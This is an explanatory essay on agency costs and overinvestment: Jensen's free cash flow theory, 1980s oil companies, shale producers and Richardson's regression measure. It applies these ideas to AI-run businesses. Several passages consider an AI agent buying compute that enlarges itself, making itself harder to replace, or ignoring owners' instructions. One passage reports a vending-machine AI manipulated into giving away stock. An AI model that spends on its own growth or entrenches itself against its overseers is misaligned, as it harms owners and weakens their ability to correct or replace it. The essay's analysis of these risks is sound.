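# When an organization's resources go into its own growth: tests from corporate finance and their use on AI-run organizations

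## What it means for an organization to serve itself

Every organization uses some of its money, staff time and equipment for the purposes it exists to serve, and some to make itself larger or more capable. Economists in corporate finance, the study of how companies raise and spend money, have long studied when that growth helps the people a company exists to serve and when it mainly helps the people who run it. They have developed terms and statistical tests for this question. It now also arises for AI-run organizations, where AI systems make most of the operating and spending decisions. These organizations can spend money on the software and computing power that make those decisions.

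### A freight company with $10 million

In an invented freight company, AI systems quote prices, plan routes, order fuel and decide what happens to the money that comes in. At the end of the year, $10 million remains after wages, fuel, repairs and taxes. The company can pay this money to its owners, buy trucks, or buy compute (processing capacity) for its own planning systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every investment pays off once, exactly a year later, and is then worthless.

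The owners are the *principal*, the people whose purposes the company exists to serve. The AI systems are the *agent*, which decides on the principal's behalf. In most of the literature the agent is a human manager, and the term here does not have its software meaning of a program that carries out tasks on its own. If the company pays out all $10 million, the principal receives it and the agent has nothing left to invest.

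Suppose the owners could earn 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk. That 8% is the company's *cost of capital*. Each $1.00 kept in the company has to become $1.08 after a year to match what the owners could earn elsewhere. The *net present value* of a project is what its future cash is worth today, discounted at that rate, minus what the project costs. The trucks cost $4 million and bring in $4.86 million. The compute costs $6 million and saves $5.4 million in fuel and drivers' hours.

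- Trucks: $4.86 million ÷ 1.08 − $4 million = +$0.5 million
- Compute: $5.4 million ÷ 1.08 − $6 million = −$1 million

So the company should buy the trucks but not the compute. Its *free cash flow* is the cash left after it has funded every project with a positive net present value, here $10 million − $4 million = $6 million. The financial economist Michael Jensen based a theory of American oil companies on this quantity in 1986. Accountants often use the same phrase for cash left after all capital spending, good or bad, so by their definition a company that spent the entire $10 million on bad projects would have a free cash flow of zero.

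If the agent buys the compute anyway, the company has *overinvested* by $6 million, the amount it spent on a project with a negative net present value. The owners hold something worth $5 million instead of $6 million in cash. This $1 million is an *agency cost*, a loss that arises because the agent chose differently than the principal would have. Money the owners spend to reduce the loss also counts as an agency cost. If they pay an auditor $0.2 million and the auditor blocks half of the purchase, the agency cost falls to $0.2 million + $0.5 million = $0.7 million.

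Another useful measure, because outsiders can compute it, is *Tobin's q*, named after the economist James Tobin. It is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors value the freight company at $60 million, and its trucks, depots and computers would cost $50 million to replace, then q = 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2. A figure above 1 suggests that assets are worth more inside the company than they cost to buy, so that expansion pays. But q is an average over everything the company owns. The same ratio for the new compute alone is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83, and outsiders can't see that figure.

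### Why the same spending can mean opposite things

If the compute will save $7.02 million instead of $5.4 million, its present value is $6.5 million and its net present value is +$0.5 million, so a loyal agent should buy it. The invoice, the servers and the growth in the company's computing budget are the same in both cases. Only the forecast of savings differs, and the agent is the party that has it.

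Unjustified growth is hard to detect because a company's accounts show how much it grew but not what investment opportunities it had. The finance scholar Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, counts this detection problem among the "toughest issues" in judging a management. Managers who seem to be destroying value may know something they cannot credibly communicate, or they may prefer their course for reasons of their own. Jensen later gave the first possibility more weight. In a 2001 paper he argued that investors are unaware of many managerial actions, at least in the short run, and that directors sometimes have to resist market pressure. Stulz remarks that a younger Jensen might have suspected managers who argued this way of entrenching themselves.

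Some rough numbers, again invented, show that the spending alone reveals little and that nearly all the force of the evidence comes from knowing the company's investment opportunities. Suppose an observer initially believes that one company in five is self-serving. Self-serving companies buy the compute nine times in ten, and loyal ones buy it six times in ten, because they often have good reason to. On seeing the purchase, the observer should raise the probability of self-service from 20% to about 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66), which is too low to justify an accusation. But suppose the observer also knows that the purchase was a bad one, which self-serving companies would still make nine times in ten but loyal companies would make only by mistake, perhaps one time in twenty. The probability is then about 82% (0.18 ÷ 0.22).

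One partial remedy is to make the company raise money from outside. A firm that needs outside funds for a $6 million purchase has to persuade lenders or new shareholders, and Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that this scrutiny can stop poor projects. A firm with $10 million in the bank can make the purchase without that scrutiny, which is a large part of why corporate finance researchers write so much about surplus cash rather than growth itself.

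The other option is to wait and see what the spending produced. In his 1993 presidential address to the American Finance Association, Jensen compared companies' outlays with the change in their value, and found that General Motors' spending on research and capital equipment over the 1980s exceeded the rise in its value by $100 billion. That figure is damning, but it took a decade to accumulate, and a loyal management that met better competitors than it had expected could have left a similar record.

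### Three things a red flag may show

When people call an organization's spending a warning sign, they may mean that it is spending more than its opportunities justify, that the spending benefits whoever decides on it, or that the spending departs from what the principal asked for. In the original freight example, all three are true, at least if the owners asked for profit. The $6 million of compute loses money, enlarges the planning systems that ordered it, and defeats the owners' purpose. The three do not always occur together, though, and small changes to the example are enough to separate them.

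Suppose the owners have told the company to become the largest haulier in the region, whatever the return, and it buys trucks that will never earn back their cost. Financially, this is overinvestment, but the agent has followed its instructions and gained nothing for itself.

Or take the profitable version of the compute purchase, with its net present value of +$0.5 million. The planning systems end up with more capacity and are probably harder to replace. If that counts as a benefit to the agent, then the agent has benefited, and the owners are half a million dollars better off. (For a human manager the benefit might be pay, rank or security. Whether an AI system needs anything like a motive before the word applies is a separate question.)

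Finally, suppose the owners have asked for every dollar to be paid out, but the agent buys the $4 million of trucks anyway, and they are a good investment. The owners may still reasonably object to an agent that treats their instructions as optional. An economist might say they have nothing to complain about, since their shares are now worth more and they can sell some if they want cash. That argument is partly persuasive for a listed company, but it doesn't apply to a charity or a government agency, where nobody holds shares to sell.

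The evidence needed depends on how an organization is said to serve itself. Showing that it spent beyond its opportunities requires an estimate of those opportunities. Showing that the decision-maker benefited requires knowing who gained and by how much. Showing that it departed from instructions requires a record of the instructions, which many organizations keep only vaguely. A regression that compares investment with Tobin's q can provide evidence of overinvestment but very little about disobedience. The principal's concerns also matter. A purchase that pays off but also strengthens the agent need not concern owners who care only about money, but it does matter to owners who want to be able to replace the agent next year.

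### From Berle and Means to agency costs

The modern form of this worry goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They described large American companies in which ownership had separated from control, because the shares were spread across so many small holders that none could direct the managers. According to the history Stulz relays, people working on the problem over the next four decades looked mainly to the law to make sure that investors got a return on their money.

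Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave a way to put a cost on the separation. Stephen Ross had already formalized contracts between principals and agents in 1973, and Jensen and Meckling used the idea of agency to explain who owns companies and why companies borrow. They divided agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on restricting its own conduct. The residual loss is the harm to the principal that remains despite both. The freight company's bill above left out bonding. If the company also spends $0.1 million on tamper-proof purchase records so that the auditor can trust them, the total becomes $0.8 million.

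A founder who owns all of a company and spends $1 of its money on a nicer office pays the whole dollar. If he has sold 90% of the shares, he pays 10 cents and the outside shareholders pay 90. In general, someone who owns a fraction α of the company bears α of each dollar spent on private benefits, so the temptation grows as α shrinks. In large public companies, α can be tiny. Jensen and Kevin Murphy found in 1990 that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, or about a third of a cent per dollar. The planning systems in the freight example own no shares, so their α is zero.

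Jensen and Meckling acknowledged a limit to this theory. It describes a firm run by an entrepreneur, and they left the large company with scattered shareholders to a later paper, which they never wrote. Jensen instead analyzed that case with Eugene Fama. They separated decision management (proposing projects and carrying them out) from decision control (approving projects and checking on them), with the board of directors at the top of the control side. This distinction may be the more useful one for AI-run organizations, because an AI system can take over nearly all of decision management while humans keep decision control.

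### How far AI-run organizations exist

As of late November 2026, AI-run organizations exist mostly as start-ups and experiments. *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, describes two Helsinki-based founders, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, who built two automated biology laboratories and then told an AI agent to build another. The agent manages a budget of roughly $500,000, buys the instruments and instructs the contractors. The laboratory is meant to teach laboratory science to AI. A spending report would correctly show an AI system investing in AI capability, but the agent is also doing exactly what the founders asked.

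A San Francisco investor gave the same reporters a second-hand account of a start-up with a drug in animal testing and no employees. She said AI agents had driven everything from the choice of disease to the design of the trial. Companies without employees can still depend on human work, and a founder in London complained that constantly checking the agents' work and giving them new tasks was exhausting. In Fama and Jensen's terms, a person still holds decision control in such companies.

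The organizations closest to the definition belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI systems in charge of small real businesses. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs page written in the voice of Luna, the AI manager of its San Francisco store, says that Luna has access to the bank account, procurement, hiring and scheduling. In reply to someone who asked why Luna does not simply mine Bitcoin, the page says that running a real business "teaches me things pure computation can't". If a human manager wrote this in an annual letter, shareholders could reasonably ask whom the store was meant to benefit, but it is weak evidence of anything when it comes from a language model answering a question. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though Luna had forgotten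 the relevant policy, which it had written itself.

Opinions differ on how well AI-run businesses perform. After an AI had run a vending machine at the offices of the AI developer Anthropic for a year, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says in its headline that the store has no customers and is losing money fast. It also describes an AI-powered vending machine, in which Andon Labs was also involved, that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock.

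Skyfall AI, another start-up, wants to go further. In July it planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of the business, according to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. In an opinion piece, *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, the sociologist Davis (2026) thinks that the main elements of a company with no employees are already in place and that only the date is uncertain. He fears an organization that pursues shareholder value so ruthlessly that it harms workers and customers, which is nearly the reverse of an organization that serves itself.

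No AI-run business in these accounts is known to have faced the freight company's choice. The Andon store is losing money, and so is the company's café in Stockholm, which has no surplus to misuse. An AI manager called Mona handles the café's hiring and stock, and human baristas make the coffee. By May the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a starting budget above $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026).

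Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, responded to unsold pastries in the summer by ending all orders of fresh food, which cut waste but drove away the lunchtime customers. The decision departed from what the owners wanted, but it did not expand the café or bring Mona any visible gain. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's token costs (the charges for the text that the model reads and writes) matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The more likely explanation for that ratio is low sales due to the lack of fresh food, though an outsider who saw only the ratio might think the café exists to pay for its own computing.

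## American oil companies after 1973: surplus cash, takeovers and debt

The American oil companies of the early 1980s had an enormous surplus, unlike the AI-run café in Stockholm. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28% of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. Michael Jensen used them as a leading example in his theory of free cash flow. Other researchers have continued to study the industry, partly because there are unusually good records of what companies spent and what they found.

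### High profits in an industry with too much capacity

Between 1973 and 1979 the price of crude oil rose tenfold. Price forecasts rose too at first, and the companies expanded. Then Americans began to use less oil, price forecasts fell, and real interest rates and the cost of finding and developing new fields rose. Jensen (1986) argues in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that by the early 1980s the industry had more refineries, distribution capacity and crude in the ground than it could use profitably. It therefore needed to shrink, even though its profits were high.

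An oil company can report high profits while losing money on exploration, because its profits come mostly from oil it already has, and the return on exploration depends on what new oil will earn. Suppose a company pumps oil from old fields at $2 a barrel. When the price rises from $3 to $30, its profit per barrel rises from $1 to $28 without any effort by its managers. A new barrel costs $20 to find and develop and will reach the market in eight years. If the price is still $30 then, the barrel will earn the same $28 margin. At a 10% cost of capital, that margin is worth $28 ÷ 1.10⁸, or about $13, today. The company therefore gets back about 65 cents in present value for each dollar it spends on exploration.

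The real figures were similar. *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a longer paper by Jensen from 1987, cites a study of 30 large oil companies by Bernard Picchi, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Picchi estimated that each dollar spent on exploration and development in 1982–84 returned between 60 and 90 cents in present value, depending on the method and the year. He recommended that 23 of the companies cut this spending at once, by perhaps 25–30%. Buying an oil company's shares was also a cheaper way to acquire oil than drilling for it. Jensen attributed the low share prices to investors valuing the oil correctly and then subtracting the money they expected managers to waste.

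But an honest manager could have drilled the same wells. In the invented example, the new barrel breaks even if the oil price rises by a little over 5% a year for eight years, and is worth about $29 today if the price rises by 10% a year. People who had just seen the price rise by an average of 47% a year for six years might not have thought it reckless to expect 5%. Jensen also gives reasons for the spending other than managers' selfishness. Organizations are slow to drop practices that have worked for decades, and politicians pressed the companies to put their very visible profits into exploration because the public believed that reserves were too low.

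The companies' purchases outside oil are harder to defend as a bet on the oil price. Mobil bought Marcor, the parent of the department-store chain Montgomery Ward. Exxon bought Reliance Electric, a manufacturer, and Vydec, which made office equipment. Sohio, Arco and Amoco each bought a mining company. Jensen ranks these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade. He blames this partly on bad luck, since the minerals industry collapsed, and partly on managers who knew little about businesses outside oil.

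He also offers a limited defense of them. When an oil company pays cash for a retailer, the retailer's shareholders receive the money and can invest it anywhere. If the oil company would otherwise have lost $100 million on bad projects, buying the retailer at a fair price prevents that loss, even if combining the two companies creates no value. Even a merger that destroys value leaves the two groups of shareholders better off in total, as long as it destroys less than $100 million. The buyer's own shareholders may well lose, because managers who would otherwise waste the money have little reason to bargain hard.

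### Why Jensen trusted debt more than dividends

Jensen's theory starts from managers' reasons to expand their companies. A larger company gives them more to command, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Companies that reward middle managers with promotions also need a steady supply of new posts. In most industries competition limits wasteful expansion, since a company that wastes money has higher costs than its rivals. Competition is weaker where a company earns far more than its costs because of something like old oil fields or a broadcasting license, and those are the activities that produce surplus cash. Outside investors can also limit expansion when a company needs their money, but the big oil companies could pay for their projects themselves, so neither competition nor investors restrained them much.

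Managers could promise to pay out the surplus as dividends, but they would still control next year's cash, and shareholders have no legal claim to a dividend that was only promised. The share price usually drops when a company cuts its dividend, which managers dislike but may accept. Lenders, however, can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment. Jensen therefore favored having companies with surplus cash borrow heavily and use the money to buy back shares. Shareholders then get a large sum now, and managers have to send much of the future cash to lenders.

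Suppose the freight company has $10 million to spend every year, and its agent always spends $4 million on trucks and the other $6 million on loss-making compute. The company then borrows $40 million at 7.5% and uses all of it to buy back shares. It now pays $3 million a year in interest, which leaves $3 million for compute after the trucks, and the annual loss on compute falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. But if only $6 million comes in during a poor year, the company has $3 million after interest and must give up a quarter of the trucks, which were worth buying.

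Jensen accepted that debt can do this kind of harm. He thought a company should borrow until a little more debt would do as much harm as good. He expected the benefit to be largest in companies with plenty of cash and poor prospects, and small in fast-growing companies that have no surplus and must ask investors for money anyway. He also thought a temporary excess of debt could be useful, because a company that can't survive in its present form has to cut its expansion programs and sell the divisions that are worth more to someone else.

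Jensen's general evidence came from changes in share prices over the two days around financial announcements. Shares rose by an average of 14% in 52 cases in which companies offered debt in exchange for their common stock, and fell by 3% when industrial companies sold new stock. Jensen counted 32 such averages from earlier studies and found that all but three agreed with his theory. He remarked that the match seemed too good, because the theory applies only to companies with surplus cash and the studies had mostly not separated those companies from the rest. He took the close match as a sign that waste was more common than most scholars believed. It could also mean that some of the price changes had other causes, such as what investors learned from the announcements about future earnings.

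### The raids and what they changed

The best-known raider was T. Boone Pickens, who ran Mesa Petroleum, a company much smaller than its targets. In the first half of the 1980s he went after Cities Service, Gulf, Phillips and Unocal, but Mesa acquired none of them. Occidental Petroleum bought Cities Service and Chevron bought Gulf, while Phillips and Unocal stayed independent by making many of the changes a raider would have made. Arco made similar changes voluntarily. Diamond Shamrock made the opposite kind of changes, and Jensen used it as a contrast.

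| Company | Shares bought back | Other changes | Effect on market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips | 53%, for $4.5 billion of debt | Cut capital spending; began a program to sell $2 billion of assets | +$1.2 billion (20%) |
| Unocal | 52%, using a $4.2 billion debt issue | Planned to reduce costs and capital spending | +$2.2 billion (35%) |
| Arco | 25%, for $4 billion | Cut exploration and development by 35–40% and the workforce by 13% | +$3.2 billion (30%) |
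| Diamond Shamrock | 6%, for $200 million | Raised exploration by $100 million a year; cut its cash dividend by 43% | −2% on the day |

Jensen's theory predicts this pattern, but debt also saves tax. The federal tax rate on large companies was 46%, and they could deduct interest from their taxable profit. By a standard formula, the saving from permanent debt is worth the tax rate times the debt. For Unocal that is 0.46 × $4.2 billion = $1.9 billion, nearly the whole gain. For Phillips it is $2.1 billion, more than the gain. These are upper limits, since companies repay debt and many lenders pay tax on the interest. Jensen replied that share prices also rose when companies exchanged common stock for preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and saves the company no tax. The average rise was 8.3%, but from only ten cases.

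Jensen estimates that shareholders also gained over $17 billion from just three of the mergers: Chevron's purchase of Gulf, Texaco's of Getty and DuPont's of Conoco. It is less clear how much of this was new wealth. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) models a declining company whose managers take as much of its cash as they can without provoking a shareholder revolt. Revolts are expensive, so shareholders who stage one recover only a fraction α of what the company would be worth if run perfectly. If that value is $60 million and α is 0.8, the managers have to keep the shareholders' stake at $48 million or more, which leaves up to $12 million for themselves.

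In this model, managers of a company with little debt always close it too late, because closure returns the capital to the shareholders and ends the managers' income. Enough debt makes them close it earlier, and a purely financial raider closes it at the right time, so the model supports Jensen on the main point. But part of the shareholders' gain from a takeover is the $12 million that the managers would have taken. Although owners have good reason to want that money back, the $17 billion may include transfers of this kind, which makes it a poor measure of how much oil companies wasted on exploration.

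Exploration did fall in the mid-1980s, but the oil price also roughly halved in 1986. Reiss (1990), in *Economic and Financial Determinants of Oil and Gas Exploration Activity*, built a model of drilling decisions and found that activity fell further in 1985–86 than the model predicted. He found some evidence that loan contracts contributed. Lenders could not tell a badly run company from a decent one in a bad year for oil, so their loan terms restricted both. The debt reduced spending, as Jensen wanted, but it probably stopped some good projects as well as bad ones.

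### Share prices when companies announced more exploration

If managers had simply misjudged the oil price, investors at the time would probably have misjudged it too, and would have had no reason to lower the share price of a company that planned to explore more. *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (McConnell and Muscarella, 1985) provides data that can be used to check this. McConnell and Muscarella collected 658 announcements of company-wide investment budgets from 1975 to 1981. For each group of announcements, they compared the average share return over the publication day and the day before with the usual two-day return in the surrounding months. They assumed that investors expected each budget to equal the last one, so they treated any change as news.

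Investors in most industrial companies favored higher investment. Share prices rose by 1.21% when a company raised its investment budget, compared with a usual 0.19%, and fell by 1.52% when a company cut it. If managers had generally been expanding their companies at shareholders' expense, share prices should have fallen when budgets rose and risen when budgets were cut.

Exploration was the main exception. In 84 cases a company announced a larger budget and planned to spend most of it on exploration and development, chiefly for oil and gas. Its shares fell by an average of 0.55%, compared with a usual gain of 0.28%. Chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred. Jensen also cited a rise in share prices after companies cut exploration, but there were only nine such cuts, and chance could easily have produced the average rise of 1.49%. Another result in the same study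 fits the pattern badly, because shares gained 2.27% in the 55 cases where a company raised a mixed budget that gave exploration less than half of the money.

McConnell and Muscarella cautioned that they had sorted the announcements into seven uses of funds, and that dividing data so finely tends to produce odd results. They thought that if companies were overinvesting, federal taxes on excess profits and limits on dividends might have pushed them into it. Colleagues had also suggested to them that a company raising its exploration budget may be revealing that it has less oil than investors thought, or that its oil costs more to develop than they expected. Either would lower the share price even if the extra drilling were sensible, so share prices alone can't show which explanation is right.

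In 1986 Jensen wrote that he had found no data inconsistent with his theory. A year later he conceded that investors' favorable reaction to larger investment budgets in every industry except oil was inconsistent with it, unless the companies announcing them tended to have no surplus cash.

### Whether the cash itself drove the spending

Another test is whether companies explored more simply because they had money. If expected profit alone guides exploration, cash flow should make no difference after accounting for profitability. Griffin (1988), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, tested this on 25 petroleum companies over 1979–85. Profitability did appear to guide exploration, but cash flow also had some separate effect, though too little to explain all of the gains from restructuring. So Jensen seems to have been partly right about the cause but too confident about how much it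 explained. Baltagi and Griffin (1989), in *Alternative Models of Managerial Behavior*, then compared Jensen's free cash flow theory with a simpler one, that some managers are just worse than others, and found considerable support for Jensen's.

Such tests are hard to interpret because a high oil price gives a company both more cash and better reasons to drill. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, avoided much of this problem by studying the oil companies' non-oil businesses. The 1986 fall in oil prices reduced the parent companies' cash without making, say, a department store a worse investment. The parents still cut their non-oil investment significantly relative to each industry's median, and the cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

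Lamont's data show that investment fell, but not whether the lost projects were any good. A follower of Jensen would say that the subsidized units were wasteful, and that the waste ended when the money did. The result fits equally well with sound businesses that outside lenders would not finance and their parents could no longer afford to.

Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed the finding itself. He reported that most of the companies were rich in cash and few behaved as if they were short of it, which weakens the explanation based on scarce outside finance. He also concluded that oil cash had no significant effect on non-oil investment, so his results don't support Jensen's explanation either.

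Auctions of drilling rights give better evidence, because records show what each company paid and whether it found oil or gas. *Cash Flow and Investment Project Outcomes* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003), a preliminary draft, matches federal auctions in the Gulf of Mexico with the accounts of about 120 companies from 1963 to 1999. When a company had more cash, it bid more for similar tracts, especially near the end of its financial year. It did not buy more tracts or larger ones, and those it bought were often less likely to produce oil or gas. If companies had been using the extra cash for good projects, they should have found more. A later version, *Profitable Investments or Dissipated Cash*, also finds that spending on leases rises with unexpected cash.

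The poor results came mostly from before 1985, which fits the idea that the takeovers improved management, though much else changed in the industry around then. However, the draft's findings don't fit well with the view of managers as empire-builders. These companies wasted cash without getting any bigger, so a test that looks only for excessive growth would miss them. The waste apparently occurred because managers with plenty of money took less care over their bids.

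### When debt paid for the expansion

In the 2010s American companies expanded quickly into shale, after horizontal drilling and fracturing made it possible to extract oil and gas from the rock. Output from a shale well drops steeply in its first few years, so a producer has to keep drilling to maintain its total output. For years, many producers spent more on wells than their operations brought in and covered the difference with bonds, bank loans and new shares. When oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, many of the weaker borrowers went bankrupt. Chesapeake Energy, one of the shale pioneers, filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

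These companies had heavy debts and no surplus cash, so on Jensen's account they should have been fairly safe from this kind of waste. But his remedy required that a company not keep the money it borrowed, and the shale producers kept it and spent it on drilling. The share-price studies he collected show how much this condition matters. Shares gained 14% when companies exchanged debt for stock, but when industrial companies sold ordinary debt for cash, their shares moved by an average of −0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

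Shale producers also often faced less scrutiny than usual when they raised money. Many banks set credit limits by the estimated value of a producer's reserves, so drilling more wells could raise how much it could borrow. Lenders who shared the managers' optimism about prices also had little reason to refuse. It is hard to say how much of the overexpansion served the managers and how much was a mistake everyone shared, and the same is true of the exploration of the early 1980s.

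Debt eventually restrained the producers, but only after much of the money was gone. If the freight company had spent its borrowed $40 million on compute, at the same return as before, it would have lost about $6.7 million. Using the loan to buy back shares instead saved it half a million dollars a year.

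## Measuring overinvestment: Richardson's study of American companies

Few industries have records as detailed as those of the drilling auctions, but in 2006 the accounting scholar Scott Richardson published a method that needs only a listed company's accounts and share price. It estimates how much the company would normally have invested, treats spending above that level as overinvestment, and compares that excess with the company's free cash flow.

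### From the accounts to an overinvestment figure

The first steps separate the cost of standing still from the cost of growing.

- Total investment = capital spending + acquisitions + research spending − cash from selling plant and equipment
- Maintenance = depreciation + amortization
- New investment = total investment − maintenance

Accountants write down the value of equipment (depreciation) and of assets such as patents (amortization) each year. Richardson used these amounts to estimate the cost of maintaining existing assets. The average company in his sample invested an amount equal to 13.1% of its assets a year, of which 5.7 percentage points went to maintenance. He built on *Sustaining Investment, Discretionary Investment, and Valuation* (Strong and Meyer, 1990), which split investment in a similar way for paper companies.

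The method then predicts each company's new investment with a regression, a calculation that finds how much weight to give each of several variables. Liu, Yin and Zeng (2021), in *Abnormal Investment and Firm Performance*, used the same equation on a longer run of American data:

New investmentₜ = α + β₁(V/P)ₜ₋₁ + β₂Leverageₜ₋₁ + β₃Cashₜ₋₁ + β₄Ageₜ₋₁ + β₅Sizeₜ₋₁ + β₆Returnₜ₋₁ + β₇New investmentₜ₋₁ + industry effect + year effect + εₜ

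Here t is the year, α is a constant and the βs are the weights. The industry and year effects adjust the prediction for what is typical of each industry and each year. The last term, ε, is the *residual*, the part of new investment that the equation does not predict. Liu and colleagues' weights have the same signs as Richardson's.

| Predictor, from the year before | Definition | Effect of a higher value on predicted investment |
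|---|---|---|
| V/P | Value of the existing business ÷ market value | Lower |
| Leverage | Debt as a share of debt plus equity | Lower |
| Cash | Cash and short-term securities as a share of assets | Higher |
| Age | How long the company has been listed | Lower |
| Size | Logarithm of total assets | Higher |
| Return | Return on the shares over the year | Higher |
| New investment | Last year's new investment as a share of assets | Higher |

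V/P measures growth opportunities, as Tobin's q does in other studies, but a high V/P means few of them. V is the shareholders' equity in the accounts plus an amount for unusually high profits. Richardson assumed that shareholders require a return of 12% a year and that 62% of any profit above that level continues into the following year. Each dollar of excess profit then adds 0.62 ÷ (1.12 − 0.62) = $1.24 to V.

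For example, a company starts the year with $90 million of equity, earns $20 million and pays out $10 million, so it ends with $100 million. Twelve percent of its starting equity is $10.8 million, and its profit exceeds that by $9.2 million. V is therefore $100 million + 1.24 × $9.2 million = $111.4 million. If the shares are worth $150 million, V/P is 0.74, and investors are paying the other $38.6 million for future growth.

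Two subtractions finish the method.

- Overinvestment = actual new investment − predicted new investment, where this is positive
- Free cash flow = operating cash flow before research spending − maintenance − predicted new investment

The second line uses cash flow before research spending because accountants normally deduct research as a running cost, while Richardson counted it as investment. Consider a company with $130 million of this cash flow and $50 million of maintenance. The regression predicts $40 million of new investment, but the company makes $55 million. Its free cash flow is 130 − 50 − 40 = $40 million, and its overinvestment is 55 − 40 = $15 million, or 37.5% of free cash flow.

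Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left after subtracting the cost of every worthwhile project. Richardson instead subtracts a statistical prediction of what a company in the same position would usually spend, so his figure can identify waste only to the extent that usual spending is good spending.

### What Richardson found, and what it might mean

Richardson studied about 58,000 company-years (one company in one year) from 1988 to 2002. On average, companies with positive free cash flow overinvested about 20% of it. Overinvestment occurred mainly in the companies with the most free cash flow, as Jensen's theory predicts. Companies with certain governance arrangements overinvested less, most clearly those with activist shareholders.

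The governance result is the less reliable of the two. Activists choose which companies to buy into, so they may have chosen ones that were already likely to invest less. Calculating residuals first and then explaining them in a second regression can also hide real effects and produce false ones, as Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018) show in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*. They name abnormal investment among the measures that researchers study this way.

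The two-step method gives biased estimates when the variables in its two steps are correlated. Suppose activists and debt both affect investment and have a correlation of 0.6. If the first regression contains only debt, its coefficient on debt will include some of the activists' effect. The second regression will then estimate the activists' effect at only 1 − 0.6² = 64% of its true size. With more variables, the estimate can be too high or too low. Some later studies ignore the sign of the residual and explain only its size, but Chen, Hribar and Melessa find in *On the Use of Absolute Residuals as Dependent Variables in Accounting Research* that this also produces both inflated and understated effects.

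Economists had been arguing for almost two decades about what the link between cash and investment means. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, start from the idea that in perfect capital markets a company's own cash should not affect its investment, because it can always raise money for a good project. In practice, lenders and investors know less than managers do, so they may charge more or refuse. A company in this position leaves good projects undone until it has the cash. Fazzari and colleagues found that investment followed cash flow more closely in the companies most likely to have trouble raising money. On this account, the owners should be pleased when the company spends its extra cash, which is the reverse of Jensen's view.

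Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, conclude that they do not. They examined how easily money could be raised by each of the companies whose investment had followed cash most closely in the 1988 study. The link between cash and investment was significantly stronger in the companies that seemed less financially constrained, both over the whole period and in individual years.

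They also gave theoretical reasons to doubt that a tighter financing constraint must produce a stronger link between cash and investment. Suppose one company pays five percentage points extra for any outside money, however much it raises, while another pays very little extra at first but more with each additional million. If each receives $1 million in cash, the first borrows $1 million less, but its last dollar of investment costs the same as before, so it invests no more. The second company's last dollar costs less, so it invests more. The first may well have the worse financing problem, but a researcher would find no link between its cash and its investment.

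Fazzari and colleagues replied in 1996 that managers' statements about their access to money may be self-serving. They also said that Kaplan and Zingales had drawn unrealistically fine distinctions and confused financing constraints with financial distress. Both sides published again in 2000. In *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*, Kaplan and Zingales argued that the criticisms either supported their claims or were incorrect. They showed that a strong link between investment and cash flow is poor evidence of a financing constraint, but that does not make it good evidence of the waste Jensen described.

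Richardson argued that the extra spending was waste, because a company with cash left over after maintenance and predicted investment should not need outside money, so a shortage of finance should not explain why it spends more. In *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, the published response to the study, Bergstresser (2006) accepts that investment is too sensitive to cash flow but finds Richardson's evidence on the reason "not convincing", and sees problems in both the concept and how Richardson applied it. He also points to an earlier attempt to separate waste from a shortage of finance by using managers' shareholdings. If waste explains the sensitivity to cash flow, that sensitivity should weaken as managers own more of the company and bear more of the cost.

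Bergstresser seems right to doubt the argument, because a financing constraint can affect the equation's results after it has ended. A company that could not raise money last year will have postponed projects. Its low investment last year lowers the equation's prediction of its investment this year. If it has a good year and catches up on those projects, the equation will show both free cash flow and overinvestment.

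### Good projects that count as overinvestment

All the company-specific predictors come from the year before, so they don't reflect anything good that happens to the company during the year. Suppose the company with $15 million of overinvestment won a large contract in February. Without the contract, it would have had cash flow of $115 million, new investment of $40 million, free cash flow of $25 million and no overinvestment. The contract brings in $15 million this year and justifies $15 million of new equipment. This produces the same figures as in the example, including the 37.5%, although the managers have done nothing wrong.

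A single contract matters little in a sample of 58,000 company-years. But if companies generally earn more cash in the same years that their prospects improve, the error will not average out, and it will look like managers wasting surplus cash. Lamont tried to get around this difficulty by studying oil companies' non-oil businesses.

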